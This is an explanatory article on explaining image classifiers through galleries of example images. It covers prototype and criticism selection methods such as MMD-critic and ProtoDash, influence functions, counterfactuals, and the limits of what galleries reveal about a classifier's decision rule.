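# Explaining an image classifier by showing example images for each class

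## What is an explanation by example images?

An explanation by example images describes an image classifier by showing pictures with the classes it assigns to them. A modern neural network has millions of internal settings, so nobody can write a readable description of it in words or numbers, and the pictures take the place of one. Researchers use the pictures to study what a network has learned and to give the people who rely on it some idea of how it will behave.

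Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of birds into species, and someone looks at nine photographs it labels "robin". All nine show a small bird with an orange-red breast, and in seven of them the bird stands on grass. Strictly, the viewer has learned only that the classifier outputs "robin" for each of these nine pictures. The pictures alone don't settle whether the output depends on the red breast, the grass, or the bird's plump outline, which is also visible in most of them. Most viewers will still draw a further conclusion, probably that the red breast decides the label. How far they can safely generalize from these pictures depends a lot on how someone picked them.

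An image classifier is a model that assigns each input image to one of a fixed set of classes, called the predicted class. The predicted class may differ from the image's true label. For example, a picture classified as "robin" could show a redstart. A set of pictures meant to explain the classifier should include the redstart, because the mistake is evidence about the classifier, though a set meant to teach someone about robins should leave it out. The classifier's decision rule is the mapping it actually implements from image features to predicted class, which may not resemble the rule in a field guide.

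The network classifies an image in two stages. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) writes them as ŷ = g(f(x)). The feature extractor f turns the image x into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the classifier head g turns the embedding into the prediction ŷ. Similar images have embeddings that lie close together, but they are similar by the network's measure, and a person may not see the resemblance.

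### Kinds of example image

Most explanations by example images look alike, with one photograph or a row of them. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, sort them by how the example relates to the model and to the image under study. In practice, this means grouping them by the question a user can answer with the example.

The usual way to show what a class is like is to give prototypes, which are typical examples of the class. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argued in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* that prototypes are rarely sufficient when the data are complex, and added criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes represent poorly. They tried this on dog breeds from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using an embedding of 2,048 numbers for each picture. Jitkrittum (2017) reproduces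 the results in slides of the same title. The criticisms included a black-and-white picture and dogs in motion for one breed, and dogs in costumes for another.

The method behind such a display summarises a set of pictures and doesn't need a classifier's outputs, so the display doesn't by itself show what a classifier relies on. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) shows the same method applied to aeroplanes from CIFAR, a collection of small photographs. The prototypes and criticisms suggest that most of the aeroplanes are passenger jets in the sky, with a minority on white backgrounds or of unusual shape. The survey concludes that the sky background is important for the plane. That seems fair as a statement about the collection, but a network trained on those aeroplanes might rely on the sky or ignore it.

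Poché and colleagues distinguish prototypes selected from the training data alone, which explain the data, from prototypes selected using the model's outputs or embeddings, which can explain the model. For instance, *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) takes as prototypes the images whose predicted class does not change during ten steps of an adversarial attack on the pixels, so the choice depends on the classifier. Other methods use networks with prototypes built into the decision rule. ProtoPNet, the best known, compares patches of a new image with patches it has stored from training images, multiplies each similarity score by a learned weight for each class, and adds up the results.

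A nearest-neighbour example has a narrower purpose, which is to explain why one particular image got its answer. It is a stored image, normally from the training set, whose embedding is closest to that of the image being explained (the query). Distance between raw pixels, ‖x − x′‖, does not depend on the model, so the neighbours it finds mostly reflect the data. Distance between the activations of the network's last hidden layer, ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, takes the model into account. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes the same kind of search as a way to audit predictions and to flag images unlike those the network was trained on. Even so, if the neighbour and the query are both red and round, a viewer may credit the colour when the network responds to the shape. Unless somebody checks, the neighbour may also have a different predicted class from the query, which makes it a confusing explanation.

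Neighbours are also not necessarily the images that taught the network its answer. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a prediction would change if one training image had been missing. Retraining the network once for every missing image would take far too long, so they estimated the effect with the formula

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

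where L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on an image. The gradient ∇L(z) gives the direction in which the training image z pulls the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse accounts for how strongly the other training images resist that pull. The remaining gradient converts the shift in parameters into a change in loss on the test image. An image on which the model does badly gets more weight, so outliers can matter more than look-alikes.

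To illustrate this, they trained two classifiers on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. One was the top layer of Inception v3, a deep network whose lower layers they left fixed. The other was a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, which worked on raw pixels. Both classified a certain test fish correctly. Training images that were further from the test fish in pixel distance had less influence on the support vector machine, and nearby fish mostly helped the classification while dogs mostly hurt it. For the deep network, some of the most helpful training images were dogs that were very unlike the test fish by the network's own measure, so a search for similar images would not have found them. But a dog is a strange explanation for why a picture was classified as "fish", and Poché and colleagues judge influential images harder to interpret than similar ones.

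The estimates are also open to some doubt. Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes in loss, but on a network with only 2,616 parameters. Poché and colleagues report a later dispute over the estimates for deep networks. One group found them fragile because their mathematical assumptions fail in such networks. Another replied that the estimates track a useful quantity that is different from the effect of retraining.

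A counterfactual image shows what would change the classifier's answer. The simplest kind is an existing image. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses the nearest training instance whose label differs from the model's prediction for the query, which is always realistic because it is a real instance. Poché and colleagues use the model's prediction on the neighbour rather than its label, so the two definitions can disagree when the model misclassifies the neighbour. The prediction is the better criterion for locating the classifier's boundary. Real photographs are sparse, so with either definition the closest one across the boundary may differ from the query in dozens of ways. A semi-factual is an image as far from the query as possible that still gets the same answer ("even if the bird were facing away, the output would be robin").

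*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) works around sparse data by swapping parts between two real images. In one example, the network classifies one photograph as a crested auklet and another as a red-faced cormorant. The network's feature extractor represents each photograph as a grid of cells. The method tries replacing each cell of the auklet with each cell of the cormorant, keeps the swap that most raises the probability of "cormorant", and repeats until the predicted class flips. Here the swap highlights the beak. A method that only marks important regions might also have marked the crown and neck, which are similar in the two birds.

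Finally, some methods generate images instead of using real photographs. *Feature Visualization* (2017) covers images generated to show what a network, or part of one, responds to. For a whole class, the method generates an image that makes the score for that class as high as possible. This image comes more directly from the model than a photograph does, but it may not look like a photograph. The viewer then has to work out how the pattern would appear in an ordinary picture of a robin.

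### One prediction or a whole class

Nearest neighbours and counterfactuals are local explanations, since each concerns one image and its predicted class. Influential images can explain a single prediction or the model in general. A set of prototypes explains a class, which is a level between a single image and the entire model. Wan and colleagues call explanations at this level semi-local, and say that they show a category from the model's perspective, including its representative samples and boundary.

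A gallery is the set of example images shown for one class, and class galleries are the main subject here. They have to explain more than local examples do. A neighbour only has to help explain one existing output, whereas the viewer is supposed to learn something from a gallery of nine robins about every image the classifier will ever call a robin.

The main alternative to example images is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of one input contributed to the output. A heatmap shows those scores as colours over the image. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, highlights the regions that mattered most by combining the network's internal activation maps with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each map. On a photograph of a robin, the heatmap might highlight the breast. This shows which region mattered in that photograph, but not whether its colour or its feather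 texture mattered, or what would matter in another photograph. A gallery of example images covers many images but doesn't mark which regions mattered in them.

### Origins

The vocabulary comes partly from psychology, which has two long-standing rival theories of how people categorise things. In prototype theory, people compare a new object with an abstract average of the category, whereas in exemplar theory they compare it with many particular members they remember. Exemplar theory more easily explains how people recognise a penguin as a bird, because a penguin is far from the average bird but similar to other penguins they remember. Machine learning has mixed the two theories' terms. A "prototype" in a gallery is usually an actual photograph that is close to the average, which a psychologist would call an exemplar.

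Artificial intelligence researchers took up the idea as case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving a similar old case, reusing its solution, revising it where necessary and retaining the result for later. An explanation by nearest neighbour uses only the retrieval step, applying it to a network that reached its answer in some other way. A case-based system bases its answer on the retrieved case, but here the comparison is made after the network has answered, so we have to check how well it reflects the network's working.

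Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, selected prototypes to make a data set "human-readable", whereas earlier work had mostly selected them to build faster or more accurate classifiers. They contrasted their approach with the common statistical practice of simplifying a problem by keeping only a few variables. Applied to 7,291 images of handwritten digits, that practice would keep a few informative pixels, while their method keeps a few informative images. They consider a prototype good if it is close to many examples of its own class and far from examples of other classes, and they want as few prototypes as possible.

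In Bien and Tibshirani's most accurate solution, the method kept only 7 of the 1,005 examples of the digit 1 but 493 of the 1,194 examples of 0, because people write 1 in much the same way and 0 in many different ways. A gallery with the same number of images for every class would hide this difference in variety. However, their method summarised a set of labelled images and did not involve a separately trained network.

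A few years later, *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015; first presented in 2014) described a model that divides a data set into clusters and learns a prototype for each one. Unlike a plain gallery, it also identifies the features that make each prototype representative. Kim, Rudin and Shah reasoned that a good example need not resemble the current case in every way. Someone who shares your taste in horror films, for instance, is a useful guide to horror films even if you disagree about cartoons. On handwritten digits, the important features included places without ink, such as the empty area on the left of a 7, where a 9 would have its loop.

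They also tested the prototypes on 24 people, who assigned recipes to clusters. For each cluster, participants saw either the ingredients of its prototype recipe or a list of top ingredients from a standard statistical model. They were right 85.9% of the time with the prototypes and 71.3% with the lists, though their ratings showed no significant preference for the prototypes. This is encouraging for examples in general, but the test was quite different from explaining a bird classifier. The material was text, the clusters were groups in the data rather than a classifier's classes, and participants saw the prototypes without the important features marked.

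## How are the images for each class chosen?

Building a gallery requires deciding which images are eligible, how to measure the similarity between two images, and what rule to use to pick the final few. Most of the mathematics concerns the rule, but the other two decisions have more effect on whether the gallery describes the classifier or just a collection of photographs.

### The pool of eligible images

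Suppose a collection contains 1,000 photographs labelled "robin". The classifier outputs "robin" for 900 of them, and also for 60 photographs of redstarts. A pool based on the true label has 1,000 photographs, including the 100 that the classifier misclassified. A pool based on the predicted class has 960, including the 60 redstarts.

A gallery meant to explain the classifier should choose images by predicted class. Otherwise, the "robin" gallery can include images that the classifier assigns to another class. But choosing by predicted class scatters the 100 misclassified robins among the galleries of other classes, where someone looking up robins won't find them, even though they are also evidence about the decision rule.

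Bien and Tibshirani choose the images for each class by their true label. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, a prototype must also be an image the network classifies correctly, which would keep the 900 and remove every redstart.

True labels also contain errors. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, sorted the images in several collections by how well the rest of the collection represents them. The outliers for the class "3" in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, included a mislabeled 9. In a similar collection of clothing pictures, many of the worst-represented "shirts" belonged with the T-shirts or the dresses. When the pool is based on labels, these errors carry over into the gallery.

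It also matters whether the pool contains training images or new ones, because networks can memorise the images they were trained on. Carlini and colleagues found odd "shirts" that resembled dresses or shorts but that the networks still classified with high confidence, and they reasoned that the networks must have memorised them as exceptions. Including such a picture in a gallery would suggest that the classifier recognises dress-like shirts in general, when it may recognise only that one. Using images held back from training avoids this problem.

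### Summarising the data or summarising the model

To test whether a gallery summarises the model, one can select the images again using a different classifier and check whether they change. If they would be the same whatever the classifier had learned, the gallery summarises the data instead.

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, ran a version of this check. They ranked the training images by similarity to a test image, once using a trained network and once using a network with random settings. Similarity between raw pixels fails because it produces the same ranking both times. Similarity in the last hidden layer passed, whether they measured it by the distance or the angle between two embeddings. The same two measures failed when they combined the activations of all the hidden layers into one list, perhaps because the early layers of even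 an untrained network preserve much of the picture. The experiments tested nearest-neighbour examples, but a rule that uses similarities to choose gallery images has the same problem.

Using an embedding from another network doesn't solve this problem, because replacing the classifier under study wouldn't change the selected images. Kim and colleagues used such an embedding for their dog breeds. It probably groups dogs more sensibly than pixels would, but the result shows how that other network represents dogs. The usual remedy is to run the same selection method on the classifier's own embedding. The documentation for Xplique, a software library for explaining neural networks, does this with the embedding from the last convolutional layer. Hanawa and colleagues didn't test that layer by itself, so it would be worth repeating the randomisation check when using it.

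One drawback of the last hidden layer is that it can discard differences within a class. Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the classes of a data set into two large ones, trained networks to tell those two apart, and checked whether the training image most similar to a test image came from the same original class. Distance in the last layer scored 0.63 on average, where 1 means the original classes always matched, while raw pixels scored 0.64. If cats and frogs are in the same merged class, their embeddings may be so close that a selection rule treats a cat and a frog as near-duplicates and shows only one. The selection would accurately reflect the layer, but a viewer would learn little about the variety of images in the class.

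The selection can also depend on the classifier through the pool of eligible images. If the pool contains only images with the predicted class "robin", even a selection based on pixels depends on the classifier to some extent, though only because its predictions determined which images were eligible. Poché and colleagues describe another option that takes little computation, which is to choose prototypes and criticisms from the data alone, run the classifier on them, and look for the ones it gets wrong.

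The same distinction applies to measuring how good a set of prototypes is. Kim and colleagues classified new digits by the label of the nearest prototype and counted errors against the true labels, so prototypes scored well if they summarised the data well. *Alike Parts* (2026) instead measures fidelity, which is how closely a nearest-prototype classifier reproduces the outputs of the model under study. It also takes into account how important each feature is to the model when selecting prototypes, and with this change one selection algorithm picked a more varied set. The paper used tabular data and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), but fidelity would suit image galleries just as well.

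### Random draws and top scores

The simplest rule is to draw images at random from the pool. On average, the gallery then contains each kind of image in the same proportion as the pool, and no one's idea of a typical robin affects the choice. But *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* points out that a random sample can contain nothing similar to a given image in the pool. If 5% of the pool shows robins in snow, a random sample of nine images will include none of them 63% of the time.

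Another rule is to show the images for which the classifier is most confident. This uses the classifier's output directly, but the ranking may mean very little. According to Carlini and colleagues, networks give most MNIST digits a probability of 0.999 or higher, even mislabeled ones, so the order depends on tiny differences. Each image is also scored independently, so the nine chosen may be nearly identical.

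*What Makes a Good Example?* (Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette, 2026) shows this with a related rule. The study used drawings of invented creatures that morph gradually from one form, at position 0, to another, at position 1. The rule ranked each drawing by its average similarity to all the others, measured using a standard network's representations, and took the top three. These were at positions 0.44, 0.50 and 0.55. A rule that scored three drawings together as a set chose those at 0, 0.50 and 0.88.

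### Covering the class

The better rule in that comparison was facility location, which looks for the set S that maximises

Σᵢ max_{j∈S} sim(i, j)

A set of chosen images is scored by adding up the similarity between each image i in the pool and the chosen image j closest to it. The score is high if every image in the pool resembles at least one chosen image. K-medoids, an older clustering method, picks k images from the pool to minimize the total distance from each image to its nearest pick. If distance is 1 minus similarity, the two rules choose the same images.

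Facility location also chooses examples similar to those people choose. When Qiu and colleagues asked 24 adults to choose creatures for teaching a beginner, the most popular single choice was the middle of the range, and the most popular set of three was the middle and both ends. Facility location matched the spread of people's choices better than either the rule based on average similarity or the rule that simply maximises the distance between the chosen drawings. With the standard network, the distance rule's third pick was at 0.11, close to an earlier pick at 0.

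The remaining rules are easier to follow with a small example. Suppose a classifier outputs "robin" for five images. Four show robins on grass, with a similarity of 0.8 between any two. The fifth shows a redstart on a wall, with a similarity of 0.1 to each of the others. Every image has a similarity of 1 to itself. If k-medoids selects two images, it picks a robin and the redstart, because with two robins, neither selected image would be similar to the redstart. The viewer sees the classifier's mistake, but the redstart makes up half of the display and only a fifth of the pool.

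Bien and Tibshirani cover the class in a way that takes the other classes into account. Around each candidate they draw a ball of radius ε, and the candidate covers every image inside it. They then look for the prototypes that minimise

(images left uncovered) + (times a prototype covers an image of another class) + λ × (number of prototypes)

The penalty λ is tiny, usually 1 divided by the number of images, so it only breaks ties. Finding the exact minimum is too slow for large collections, so the preferred algorithm is greedy. It repeatedly adds the image that currently brings the largest improvement and stops when no image brings any. The user sets ε, for instance by cross-validation, and this value determines the number of prototypes.

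With a moderate ε, one robin covers all four robins, and the redstart is then chosen because it covers itself. But if the pool for another class contains a similar redstart that the classifier recognised, adding the misclassified one would cover one image correctly and one wrongly. The λ penalty makes that a slight loss, so the algorithm leaves it out. Bien and Tibshirani intended this. Their digit prototypes include 7s with and without a serif but exclude any 7 that looks too much like a 1. This gives a clear picture of each class, but it can leave out ambiguous images near another class, which are often the ones where people most want to know what the classifier does.

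### MMD-critic

MMD-critic is the method that Kim and colleagues introduced to select prototypes and criticisms. It looks for a small set whose average matches the average of the whole pool. It starts from a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that gives the similarity between two images. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they get further apart, with γ controlling how fast. A kernel implicitly places every image in a space with a great many dimensions. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is the distance in that space between the average position of one set of images and the average position of another. For a pool of n images and a set S of prototypes, its square is

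MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/(n|S|)) Σᵢ Σ_{j∈S} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/|S|²) Σ_{i∈S} Σ_{j∈S} k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where |S| is the number of prototypes, and sums without a stated range run over the whole pool. The term with 1/n² is the average similarity within the pool, which doesn't depend on the choice of prototypes. Making MMD² small therefore amounts to making the following score large:

J(S) = (2/(n|S|)) Σᵢ Σ_{j∈S} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (1/|S|²) Σ_{i∈S} Σ_{j∈S} k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

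The formula takes the prototypes' relevance, which is twice their average similarity to the pool, and subtracts their redundancy, which is the average similarity among the prototypes.

Trying every possible set is hopeless, since there are about 1.8 × 10²¹ ways to choose nine images from 960. MMD-critic uses greedy search instead. It starts with no prototypes, adds the image that gives the highest J, and repeats this until it has as many as the user wants. With the five images, the scores are:

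| Prototypes | Relevance | Redundancy | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robin | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| The redstart | 0.56 | 1.00 | −0.44 |
| Two robins | 1.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| One robin and the redstart | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Three robins | 1.40 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Two robins and the redstart | 1.12 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The first two prototypes are both robins, even though they look much alike. A viewer shown only these two would not learn that the classifier also labels redstarts as robins, or that such images make up a fifth of the pool. They would probably think that the class is narrower and the classifier more accurate than they really are. The redstart is included only if there is room for a third prototype, so whether a viewer sees the mistake can depend on the size of the gallery.

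Greedy search comes with a guarantee, under conditions that Szabó (2017), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, a set of slides on the method, sets out clearly. The score has to be zero for the empty set, it must never fall when an image joins the set, and each image must add less to a larger set than to a smaller set within it (this last property is submodularity). Greedy search then reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. For J, it is sufficient that

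- no similarity is negative, and every image has the same positive similarity K* to itself
- this self-similarity exceeds the sum of the image's similarities to all the others
- no two different images have a similarity above K*/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3).

For five images the last limit is 1/162, or about 0.006, and the similarities in the example, 0.8 and 0.1, are far above it. For 1,000 images the limit is roughly one billionth. Xplique's documentation recommends the Gaussian kernel, saying that it meets the requirement, but it does so only if γ is large enough. Every image then resembles almost nothing except itself, and J is close to 2/n − 1/|S| whichever images are in S. The score then hardly distinguishes a typical robin from a redstart, so the guarantee is of little use for real galleries. Greedy search may still work well without the guarantee. In the example it finds the best pair and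 the best set of three.

To find criticisms, MMD-critic uses what statisticians call the witness function:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/|S|) Σ_{j∈S} k(x, xⱼ)

The witness value of image x is its average similarity to the pool minus its average similarity to the prototypes. It is positive where the prototypes under-represent the pool and negative where they over-represent it. With two robins as prototypes, the redstart has a witness value of 0.28 − 0.10 = 0.18, and each of the two remaining robins has 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10. The method chooses the image with the largest absolute value as the criticism, which here is the redstart.

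When the user wants several criticisms, the method looks for the set C that maximises

Σ_{l∈C} |f(x_l)| + log det K_{C,C}

where K_{C,C} is the table of similarities among the criticisms. Its determinant is 1 for a single criticism and drops towards 0 when two criticisms are nearly the same, so the logarithm penalises repetition. The redstart and a robin together score 0.28 − 0.01 = 0.27, while two robins score 0.20 − 1.02 = −0.82. Here the penalty for similar criticisms is about five times the size of their witness values. Where that happens in a real gallery, the criticisms may owe their places more to being different from one another than to anything the prototypes missed.

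In a review that NIPS published with *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (2016), a reviewer objected that this part of the method looks like ordinary outlier selection and that the paper didn't compare it with any outlier method. In the example with two prototypes, an outlier detector would also pick the redstart. With three prototypes, the method and an outlier detector give different results. The redstart is then already in the gallery and takes up a third of it, so robins are under-represented, with a witness value of 0.13, and the criticism is an ordinary robin. A viewer who has learned that criticisms are unusual images may waste time looking for something wrong with it.

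### Prototypes with weights

MMD-critic counts every prototype equally, so it can only show that one kind of image is commoner than another by showing more of that kind. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, attach a weight of zero or more to each prototype instead. Their method maximises

l(w) = Σⱼ wⱼ μⱼ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where μⱼ is the average similarity of image j to the pool and only the chosen prototypes have weights above zero. At each step, ProtoDash adds the image for which l would rise fastest as its weight leaves zero, and then recalculates all the weights.

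In the example, the method first picks a robin and gives it a weight of 0.70. The rate of increase is then 0.14 for another robin and 0.21 for the redstart, so it picks the redstart second. The final weights are 0.68 for the robin and 0.21 for the redstart, about three to one. The gallery has to show these weights, perhaps through the size of each picture, or the viewer will think the two kinds are equally common.

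Gurumoorthy and colleagues also describe a slower version, ProtoGreedy, which works out the best weights for every candidate before choosing one. Here it would choose a second robin, by a score of 0.272 to 0.267. They found the performance of the two versions practically indistinguishable, but in this example only one of the two galleries would show the viewer the mistake.

ProtoDash works with any symmetric positive definite kernel, without MMD-critic's extra conditions. Its objective is only weakly submodular, so the guarantee is weaker and depends on the similarities in the pool. It needs no separate procedure for choosing criticisms, since the examples with the least weight can serve as criticisms. It can also choose prototypes from one collection to represent another. In one experiment, Gurumoorthy and colleagues gradually increased the share of a single digit in the target collection,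 and ProtoDash picked more examples of that digit and gave them more weight. Someone could use this method to choose public images that represent the images a classifier receives in use, which may be private.

A later method, *SPOT*, also gives prototypes weights, but it measures the mismatch as the least total effort to move the weight from the prototypes onto the images of the pool. If effort is 1 minus similarity, it would choose a robin and the redstart in the example and give them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, their exact shares. Its objective is submodular, so the 63% guarantee still holds for greedy search.

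### Using the classifier's decision

Even when they run on the classifier's own embedding, all the covering and averaging methods use only the feature extractor f, not the classifier head g. Two images may have very different embeddings even if the difference does not affect the head's output. For this reason, *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* criticizes MMD-critic for using the classifier's decisions only indirectly, and proposes ranking images by how hard it is to change the classifier's decision.

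For each pixel in an image, the procedure computes whether making it slightly brighter or darker would make the classifier do worse. It then changes every pixel by a tiny fixed amount in that direction and repeats. Images that are still classified correctly through ten steps are prototypes, and images that are misclassified after one step are criticisms. In a related experiment in the same paper, up to ten steps cut a network's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%. With those settings, about a tenth of the images the network originally classified correctly would qualify as prototypes.

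This uses the whole classifier, but a criticism chosen this way may not look unusual to a person, because the pixel changes are too small to see and an ordinary-looking robin may be one step from the boundary. The rule also doesn't select for variety, so the surviving images could all be much alike. Carlini and colleagues preferred to measure the size of the smallest change that flips the decision, which is more accurate but 10 to 100 times slower. They found that networks classify MNIST's 1s with very high confidence even though small changes easily flip them. A fixed cut-off might therefore leave the 1s with hardly any prototypes, so ranking the images within each class would be safer.

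Such a ranking may not reveal much about one particular classifier. Carlini and colleagues compared five ways of scoring how well a collection represents an image, including this one and average confidence. The scores mostly agreed, and they changed little when the network's architecture changed. The researchers took the scores to be properties of the training data, and had deliberately rejected measures that varied from model to model. Perhaps networks trained on the same pictures learn similar rules, in which case similar galleries are correct for all of them. Or perhaps some pictures are easy for any network, whatever rule it uses. We can't tell from the gallery which is true. A method of choosing images can therefore depend on the classifier in principle and still produce a gallery that mostly summarises the data.

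People also often disagree about which image is the best prototype. When fifty people looked at the same grids of nine images, they agreed on the least representative image 80% of the time, but on the most representative one only 27% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing.

### Influence on training and the viewer's knowledge

A gallery can also show the training images that most influenced the classifier's predictions, using Koh and Liang's influence estimates. These depend on the model and passed Hanawa and colleagues' randomisation test. But the training image with the highest estimate often came from a different class than the one predicted for the test image, and the estimates scored 0.37 on average in a test where 1 means the classes always match. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018) selects prototypes by a related measure, which also compares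 images by how they would change the model's parameters. That measure scored only 0.23 in Hanawa and colleagues' tests. The score rose to 0.996 when Hanawa and colleagues compared only the directions of two images' gradients, not their lengths. This fits the tendency of outliers, which have long gradients, to dominate estimates that include length. Comparing directions is probably the better choice for a class gallery.

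These rules choose the same images for every user, whereas *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) tailors them to each one. It first extracts concepts, such as colour or shape, from the classifier's internal features. The user then labels some images, and the method estimates from these labels how well the user applies each concept, on a scale from 0 to 1. It combines these estimates with the classifier's later layers to form a simulated user, g, which predicts how the real user would label any image. If the classes are red cylinders, red cubes, orange cylinders and orange cubes, a user who attends only to colour will confuse the two red classes, so the images should teach them about shape.

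To pick the images, Rong and colleagues compute

g(y | x) − g(y | x, e)

for each training image x, where y is the predicted class and e is a heatmap for that image. This is how far the simulated user's confidence in the classifier's answer falls once the heatmap is added. The images with the largest falls go to the user, with their heatmaps and predicted classes. The reasoning comes from educational psychology, where people learn more from correcting an error they were sure of. But the formula measures the fall in confidence and not how wrong the person is. An image on which confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.5 outranks one on which it was 0.1 all along, although the person is further from the classifier's answer on the second image. The method also scores each image separately, so, as with ranking by confidence, several of the chosen images may make the same point. Bayesian Teaching, the main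 method that Rong and colleagues compared it with in a test on 100 people, also models the learner but gives everyone the same examples.

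## What can the images show about the decision rule, and what can they not show?

A gallery chosen by predicted class shows that the classifier assigns the label to every image in it, so the class is at least as varied as the gallery. If one of nine "robin" photographs shows the bird in snow and another shows it in flight, the classifier can output "robin" without grass or folded wings in the image. A single redstart in the gallery proves that the class isn't limited to robins. These conclusions hold no matter how someone picked the images, provided the labels are the classifier's outputs.

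The images in a gallery can rule out any decision rule too narrow to include them, but no number of them can rule out a rule that is too broad. For example, a classifier that called every picture a robin would still have a convincing gallery if someone chose only pictures of robins.

### Twelve cows on grass

Take a gallery of twelve images with the predicted class "cow", each showing a cow on grass. At least four rules would fit it. The classifier may output "cow" when it detects a cow's shape, when it detects grass, only when it detects both, or when it detects either. These rules differ on images that the gallery doesn't contain:

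| Rule | Cow on grass | Cow on a beach | Empty field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow shape | cow | cow | not cow |
| Grass | cow | not cow | cow |
| Both | cow | not cow | not cow |
| Either | cow | cow | cow |

The cow on a beach and the empty field are probe images, chosen because the four rules classify them differently. Each rule gives a different pair of outputs, so the two images together are enough to tell the rules apart.

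More images of cows on grass wouldn't help distinguish the four rules, because all four output "cow" for them. The useful images break the correlation by showing a cow without grass or grass without a cow. Another class's gallery sometimes already contains one, such as a horse on grass with the predicted class "horse". That image provides similar evidence to the empty field, but it is weaker because the horse's shape may have outweighed the grass.

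The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that the same examples can fit more than one rule. An object is grue if someone observes it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Nobody can test which of these hypotheses is right until the date has passed, but anyone with access to the classifier can test its rule now by running it on a photo of a cow on a beach.

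The number of possible rules grows very quickly with the number of features. If n features can each be present or absent, there are 2ⁿ combinations. If every image in the gallery has the same combination, the gallery shows the output for only that one, which leaves 2^(2ⁿ − 1) possible rules. For two features, cow shape and grass, there are eight. These are the four in the table and four odd ones that label an empty beach "cow". For three features there are 128. With ten features, testing every remaining combination would take 1,023 probe images, so in practice people have to assume something about the rule. If they can assume that exactly one of eight features decides the label, three probes are enough, each containing half of the features still in question.

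Twelve images of cows on grass can be evidence for some rules over others if they were drawn at random. Suppose a collection holds 9,000 cows on grass, 1,000 cows on beaches and 3,000 empty fields, and the twelve were drawn from everything in it that the classifier labelled "cow". If the rule requires both cow shape and grass, all twelve must be cows on grass. The chance of that result is about 28% if cow shape alone decides, 3% if grass alone decides, and 1% if either is enough. A viewer can only reason this way after learning that the draw was random and that the collection contained beach cows and empty fields. Most galleries aren't random draws, and a method that selects typical images could show twelve cows on grass under any of the four rules.

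Real probes are also harder to interpret than the table suggests. Moving the cow to a beach adds sand as well as removing grass, so if the classifier misses the cow, the sand may be the cause. Trying a road and a snowfield too would help check this. The classifier also has to assign the empty field to one of its classes, so it may output "cow" only because no other class fits better.

Networks usually add up evidence instead of applying a yes-or-no rule, which can make the labels on probe images misleading. Suppose a clear cow shape adds 3 to the score, grass adds 2, and the classifier outputs "cow" above 2.5. The cow on the beach scores 3 and gets the label, while the empty field scores 2 and doesn't, so the labels suggest that only cow shape matters. But a half-hidden cow whose shape adds only 1.5 would score 3.5 on grass and 1.5 on the beach, so it would get the label only on grass. Grass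 therefore decides the label in unclear cases, which are probably the ones where people most need to know what the classifier relies on. Comparing scores as well as labels would reveal this, as would probes with half-hidden cows.

### What an image is an example of

In philosophy, exemplification is the relation between an example and what it is an example of. Catherine Elgin (2011), in *Making Manifest*, argues that it is as important in science as in art, because experiments use it to reveal aspects of nature. To exemplify a feature, an example must both have the feature and refer to it. A paint company's sample card has a size, a weight and a colour, but it exemplifies only the colour. In another essay, Elgin points out that an example can therefore differ from what it stands for in the respects it doesn't exemplify, which is how a scientific idealisation can be strictly false and still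 informative.

Sara Mann's *Understanding via exemplification in XAI* (2024) applies the theory to image classifiers (XAI is short for explainable AI). Mann considers the aim of understanding why a classifier assigns certain images to a class, and takes this to include being able to judge whether a new image would get the same label. Mann accepts that such understanding will usually be partial, because a modern network uses more features than a few pictures can display.

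To learn about the decision rule from an example image, a viewer has to work out which of the image's many features it illustrates, and whether those features belong to every image in the class, to typical ones, or only to a minority. The viewer usually can't tell from the image alone, because the answer depends on how someone chose or made it.

Elgin's theory, as Mann presents it, sorts the features of an example into three kinds. Exemplified features are the ones the viewer should carry over to other cases. Inert features are irrelevant, like the typeface of a caption. Scaffolding features help point out the exemplified ones, like the small arrows in some field guides. In the photographs of cows, the grass is exemplified if the classifier uses it along with the cow's shape, and inert if the classifier uses only the shape. The photographs are the same either way, and Mann expects viewers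 to rely on what they know about the animal and so overlook a watermark or background that the classifier may be using.

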